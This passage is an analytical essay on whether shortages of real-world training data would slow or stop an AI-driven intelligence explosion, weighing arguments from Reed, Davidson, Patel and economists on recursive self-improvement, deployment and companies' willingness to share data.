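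This argument is persuasive for questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a change lowers prediction error, but it leaves open what a developer should measure. It also treats delay only as a drawback, whereas some developers now want more of it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, so outsiders can't tell whether it keeps to the rule.

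## Whether automated AI research could do without outside data

If AI agents did all AI research, including the decisions people still make, they might set off a **software intelligence explosion**, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement through software research, with little new hardware. Some forecasters expect such an explosion to take AI past the best humans in every field within about a year, before most firms have adopted the technology. Reed thinks the agents would run short of data to learn from, but Davidson thinks a shortage would only slow them down.

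### Practice without a record

Reed's first premise in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) is that AI systems get good at what they practise. He would expect their abilities to be more even if they came from a single, growing general intelligence. Instead, a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds RL environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model.

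Skills carry over between subjects to some extent. For example, Absolute Zero's practice on code improved its maths. One reader of Reed's essay objected that networks sometimes suddenly begin to generalise after long training, so today's uneven abilities may not last.

Reed's second premise is that AI companies lack the material their models would need to practise most tasks. The web is full of writing about negotiating, managing and fighting but has few records of people doing these things step by step. Training on such writing, he says, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He found that Claude could write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but wasn't great at playing it. Code is an exception, because a program's text is the finished work rather than a description of it.

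He asks how far AI coding would have come if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have needed tens of billions of hours to produce the missing material. He thinks most other tasks already lack comparable online material.

The third premise is that better sample efficiency can't help where there are no data, since even a learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. Reed also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, because a lot of the apparent progress in training methods may come from better data, as the experiment with yearly recipes and text collections suggested for small models. But his argument is weaker where the relevant data are scarce rather than absent, as they are for most jobs. A trainee accountant learns from textbooks, a few worked examples and some months of supervised practice, and a sufficiently efficient AI system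 might manage with the same.

### What only a market can reveal

Reed's fourth premise is that simulation can't replace outside data, for two reasons. First, AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation is good if they don't yet understand the task. Suppose a model designs a test of how well its successor would perform as president of the United States. The successor's score might rise for years without anyone knowing whether it would make a better president. Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated data centre would appear to approach superintelligence while only getting better at its own tests.

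The second reason is that some of the data don't exist yet. Reed calls this point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can run an economy well because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people. Prices let each of them act on what the others know.

A planner with enough surveys might collect some scattered knowledge. Reed goes further and argues that people's choices in a market create information that didn't exist before, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

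This is a good argument against simulating a market, but it applies to human firms too. Even an experienced entrepreneur has to launch a product to find out whether people will buy it. If an AI system had to do the same, its only disadvantage would be that it lacks the entrepreneur's decades of experience with buyers. The argument is strong for consumer products but barely applies to mathematical proofs.

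Reed concludes from these premises that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of it themselves, to reach superintelligence across all fields. He admits that the premise about missing data is partly a guess.

### An explosion through deployment

Dwarkesh Patel also expects progress to depend on deployment, but for a different reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that developers are training models in advance to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if those developers were close to an AI that learned as people do, because the AI could pick up such skills on the job.

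Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning. A chatbot can write notes for its next session, but he doubts that notes are enough for a whole job. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and writes down what she learned. A second student, who has also never played, reads the notes, takes her turn, and writes notes for a third, so no student builds on her own practice.

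In an essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says he expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once models can learn on the job. Copies of a model would work in thousands of different jobs, and the developer would combine what they learned. A thousand copies working for a year would gain a thousand years of experience, and every copy could benefit from all of it. Patel thinks this could happen even without a software intelligence explosion. The blogger Zvi disputes part of Patel's argument in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks models at roughly their present level could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

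Reed therefore sees deployment mainly as a slow and expensive requirement, whereas Patel thinks it could lead to very fast progress once someone has found the right learning algorithm. Pooled experience has diminishing returns, though, as does data from extra users.

### Three kinds of shortage

Davidson replied to arguments like these in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026). He borrowed a distinction between three kinds of data shortage from Herbie Bradley, whose posts also influenced Reed. A developer can lack *quantity* (more data like the data it has), *quality* (data that show the same skills done better) or *coverage* (data on skills missing from what it has). More Wikipedia articles would add quantity, expert solutions to maths problems would add quality, and a recording of someone building a spreadsheet would add coverage if the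 developer had only finished spreadsheets.

He then asks which of these could hold AI back in each of three phases:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger training runs | Already reduces them too | Could be a serious problem if skills from RL transfer poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant problem | Harder to improve once AI surpasses the best people | Nobody has written about the newest techniques |
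| AI spreads to other work | Not treated separately | Not treated separately | AI has to learn thousands of jobs it hasn't practised |

Davidson concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. His main claim is about what happens after AI research is automated.

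By his definition, the second phase starts when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. People and AI would still have different strengths, so he guesses that together they might do ten times as much thinking as people alone. Research also needs computing power, and if thinking and computing power each count for half, the rate of software progress is multiplied by the square root of ten, or about three.

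He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter in this phase. More efficient training produces the same ability with less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But he says the explosion could stop because some improvements work well only in larger training runs, which need more computing and data. If computing power stays fixed, progress might be only half as fast.

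Forecasters use *r* to describe whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Halving them gives 0.6 to 0.95, too low for progress to accelerate. Davidson counts this constraint as a shortage of computing rather than data, which is reasonable, but it means that his answer on data doesn't settle whether the explosion happens.

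### Beyond what people can teach

Developers have improved their data largely by drawing more on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily obtain this way. To go beyond that ceiling, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist.

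Davidson thinks developers can train models beyond the level of human experts, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. A model can also think for a long time about a problem and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Both methods are harder than copying an expert. But Davidson notes that developers are already close to expert level in many areas, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the extra difficulty is probably small. The difficulty probably also depends on the subject, since a proof checker works just as well above human level but a rubric doesn't.

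The second problem is that AI systems will invent techniques nobody has written about. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, the only material about it will be the system's own notes. The system might therefore match human researchers on the old method but fall behind them on the new one. Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

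A developer could meet the need for more training text by having models write varied explanations and examples, or reduce that need by making training more efficient. Training on rephrased web pages has worked, which partly supports the first option, but the facts in those pages came from people. An explanation of a new technique would need another source for its facts, such as experiments.

A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a harder objection. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so perhaps AI can't sustain an explosion until it already learns as efficiently as people do. That would make Davidson's argument circular, because he expects the explosion to produce the efficient learner. He partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he says that people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that without people AI could compensate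 with constant testing. That could work where tests take few resources, but the research would depend heavily on experiments.

### Whether each step still gets shorter

Davidson thinks these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because losing human data makes each step beyond human level harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step still takes half as long as the one before.

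This depends on the delay being a constant *percentage*. The result changes if it is a fixed number of months or if the percentage grows:

| Step | No delay | Always 50% longer | Always 6 months longer | 2, then 4, 8 and 16 times as long | 3, then 9, 27 and 81 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 24 | 81 |
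| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 24 | 121.5 |

With a fixed delay of six months, the steps keep getting shorter but never fall below six months. This is the likely pattern if each step has to wait for a long training run or an experiment of fixed length. If the delay factor doubles at every step, it exactly cancels the acceleration, and if it triples, progress slows down. In general,

*length of the next step ÷ length of this one = the ratio without delays × the growth in the delay factor*

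Progress accelerates only while the result is below 1. In this example, the ratio without delays is one half, so progress accelerates only if the delay factor less than doubles at each step.

The delay could grow as AI systems take on longer tasks, because it may take longer to find out whether they did them well. A program's tests finish in minutes, but the results of a five-year business plan arrive over five years. However, a more capable system might find earlier signs of success, which would shorten the delay. Davidson gives a good reason why the delay needn't grow within AI research, but he offers no measurements. He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

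*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay as a separate quantity that can change over time. In its model, self-improvement also depends on how much research benefits from better AI and how quickly further improvements get harder. Some of the potential gain may be lost during development. A forecast that uses a single figure for the speed of research can miss a change in any of these factors.

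### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. In their basic loop, better training methods produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better methods. The strength of the loop is a product:

*return to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better methods*

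Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these terms is above 1. The first term is about 1, because training efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown roughly threefold a year. The estimate of the last term uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in training efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to produce another 1% gain, so a full point has to make research about 15% more productive.

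Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is about 9%. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with models that score 16 points higher, whose users at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity. At 9%, each 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.5%. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and using Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain lowers the 9% figure to below 3%. But the gain from each new point seems to be rising, so an average over past models may understate how strong the loop is now.

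A shortage of data could weaken the loop by reducing how much capability a better method adds. If that gain fell by half, each point of capability would have to make research about 31% more productive. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis in which most better methods compensate for limited data, and another in which most progress in methods is really progress in data. They add that developers may be able to filter web text only once, but AI could help build many more practice environments. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say the evidence that data or anything else would stop an acceleration isn't overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

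The wider economy adds a second loop. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, and those improve the models. This is close to Patel's explosion through deployment. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated both loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth became explosive within six years. That is much slower than the scenarios Reed criticizes, and it depends partly on the wider economy.

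### Where Reed and Davidson part

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The basic loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising training while improving slowly at medicine or management, especially if data on those subjects were scarce. This is close to what Reed means by a Goodhart singularity. Chan and colleagues similarly expect data to constrain AI research less than it constrains biology.

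Narrow progress could still become broad if AI researchers discovered a much more efficient way to learn. Davidson thinks this is likely. He accepts that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks, so a network trained on chess can't play Go. But a *learning algorithm*, the procedure that produces the trained network, often transfers well. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna, and they can use it to learn string theory.

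These examples don't fully support Davidson's argument. AlphaZero had the exact rules of every game it learned, and Transformers needed large collections of images to learn image recognition. A transferable algorithm still needs data from the new field. We also tend to remember the algorithms that spread to other fields and forget the ones that didn't. Human learning transferred in the opposite direction from the one Davidson needs. Evolution shaped it over millions of years in the physical world, and it also worked for abstract problems, whereas Davidson needs an algorithm developed mostly on digital problems to work in the physical world.

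Reed raises a similar objection, asking how AI researchers could choose between two learning algorithms without a realistic variety of problems to try them on. Davidson suggests they develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as a video game, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system. They would add a few real-world tasks, look for failures and repeat the process. He points out that developers, unlike evolution, can aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it.

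This seems likely to work for office jobs done on a computer, because the test closely resembles the work. It's less certain for jobs that depend on touch, trust or results that take years to appear. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as Davidson's supporters often mention, but has already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move.

They also disagree about how much real-world data it would take to confirm that an algorithm works. The statistics used to test self-driving cars apply here too. If an algorithm learned all of 30 real jobs chosen at random, developers could be 95% confident only that it would fail on no more than about 10% of jobs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 jobs without a failure. Running that many trials would be manageable if each took weeks but would cause a serious delay if each took years. Success on digital tasks alone doesn't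 provide the same assurance, because digital tasks aren't a random sample of the world's work.

The study that replaced most AI experiments with predictions gives Davidson some support, since a few real results were enough to correct the predictions. But those results were exact and quick to get, and a few may not be enough when each one is slow or ambiguous.

### A thousand workers for four months

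Davidson agrees that even a very efficient learner needs real-world data to learn real jobs. He estimates that 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right:

*1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years*

These are working years, so at 40 hours a week each person would record about 700 hours. Recording 1,000 different jobs at $50 an hour per person would cost about $35 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing, so this would be a large but not absurd sum for companies that expected to automate much of the economy.

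But 1,000 people recorded for four months don't provide the same experience as one person with a 300-year career, because none of the recordings could show a consequence that takes longer than four months to appear. A recording made between May and August would miss most companies' annual accounts, and it wouldn't show whether a manager's new employee was still doing well two years later. Recording more people wouldn't help with such jobs. The developer would have to record for longer or find older records of what people did and how it turned out.

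Video also captures people's actions better than their reasons. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. He also finds that a shortage of experts holds up his work, since there are only so many top specialists in attacking AI systems to hire. Davidson's plan assumes a better algorithm that can learn from messy recordings, much as an apprentice learns by watching, so the limits of current methods don't refute it. For skills specific to one role, he expects AI to shadow the one person who has them, which would take longer.

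Reed applies the same idea to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He thinks that even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, developers would first need months of recordings. He expects their first attempt to fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to stretch the process over several more years. Neither he nor Davidson can point to a trial on that scale.

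### Companies that won't share

TSMC would also have to agree. Many companies depend on knowledge their competitors lack, and AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks developers could persuade companies by paying them more than they ever expect to earn, perhaps in shares. Developers could also train a separate model for each company and keep competitors from using it. Separate models seem more realistic, because each company would keep its advantage. But the developer couldn't combine what the models learn, so each would learn more slowly, which would also weaken Patel's explosion.

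A high price may not be enough to get companies to sell their data either. In one of Davidson's examples, three companies supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the one scarce ingredient. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before, so no pair wants to sell first. All three would gain by agreeing to sell together and split the $9 equally, but each would then get $3, and any of them could get $4 by holding out.

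Davidson expects competition to push most reluctant companies into adopting AI, because a company without it will struggle once a rival adopts it. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. The estimate doesn't cover hospitals, government departments or monopolies, which may face less competitive pressure. He also accepts that employees may resist training their replacements and that privacy law could cause delays, though he doubts the legal barriers are strong.

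Reed concludes that companies and governments with good records of real work have more power than they realise. He cites Ukraine, which is already using its war data as leverage, and thinks Europe's long industrial history could give it a similar advantage. Developers might avoid negotiating for this data by entering an industry themselves, for example by building a factory, hiring workers and recording everything that happens there. They would own the data, but they would still have to wait for real orders, customers and breakdowns to produce it.
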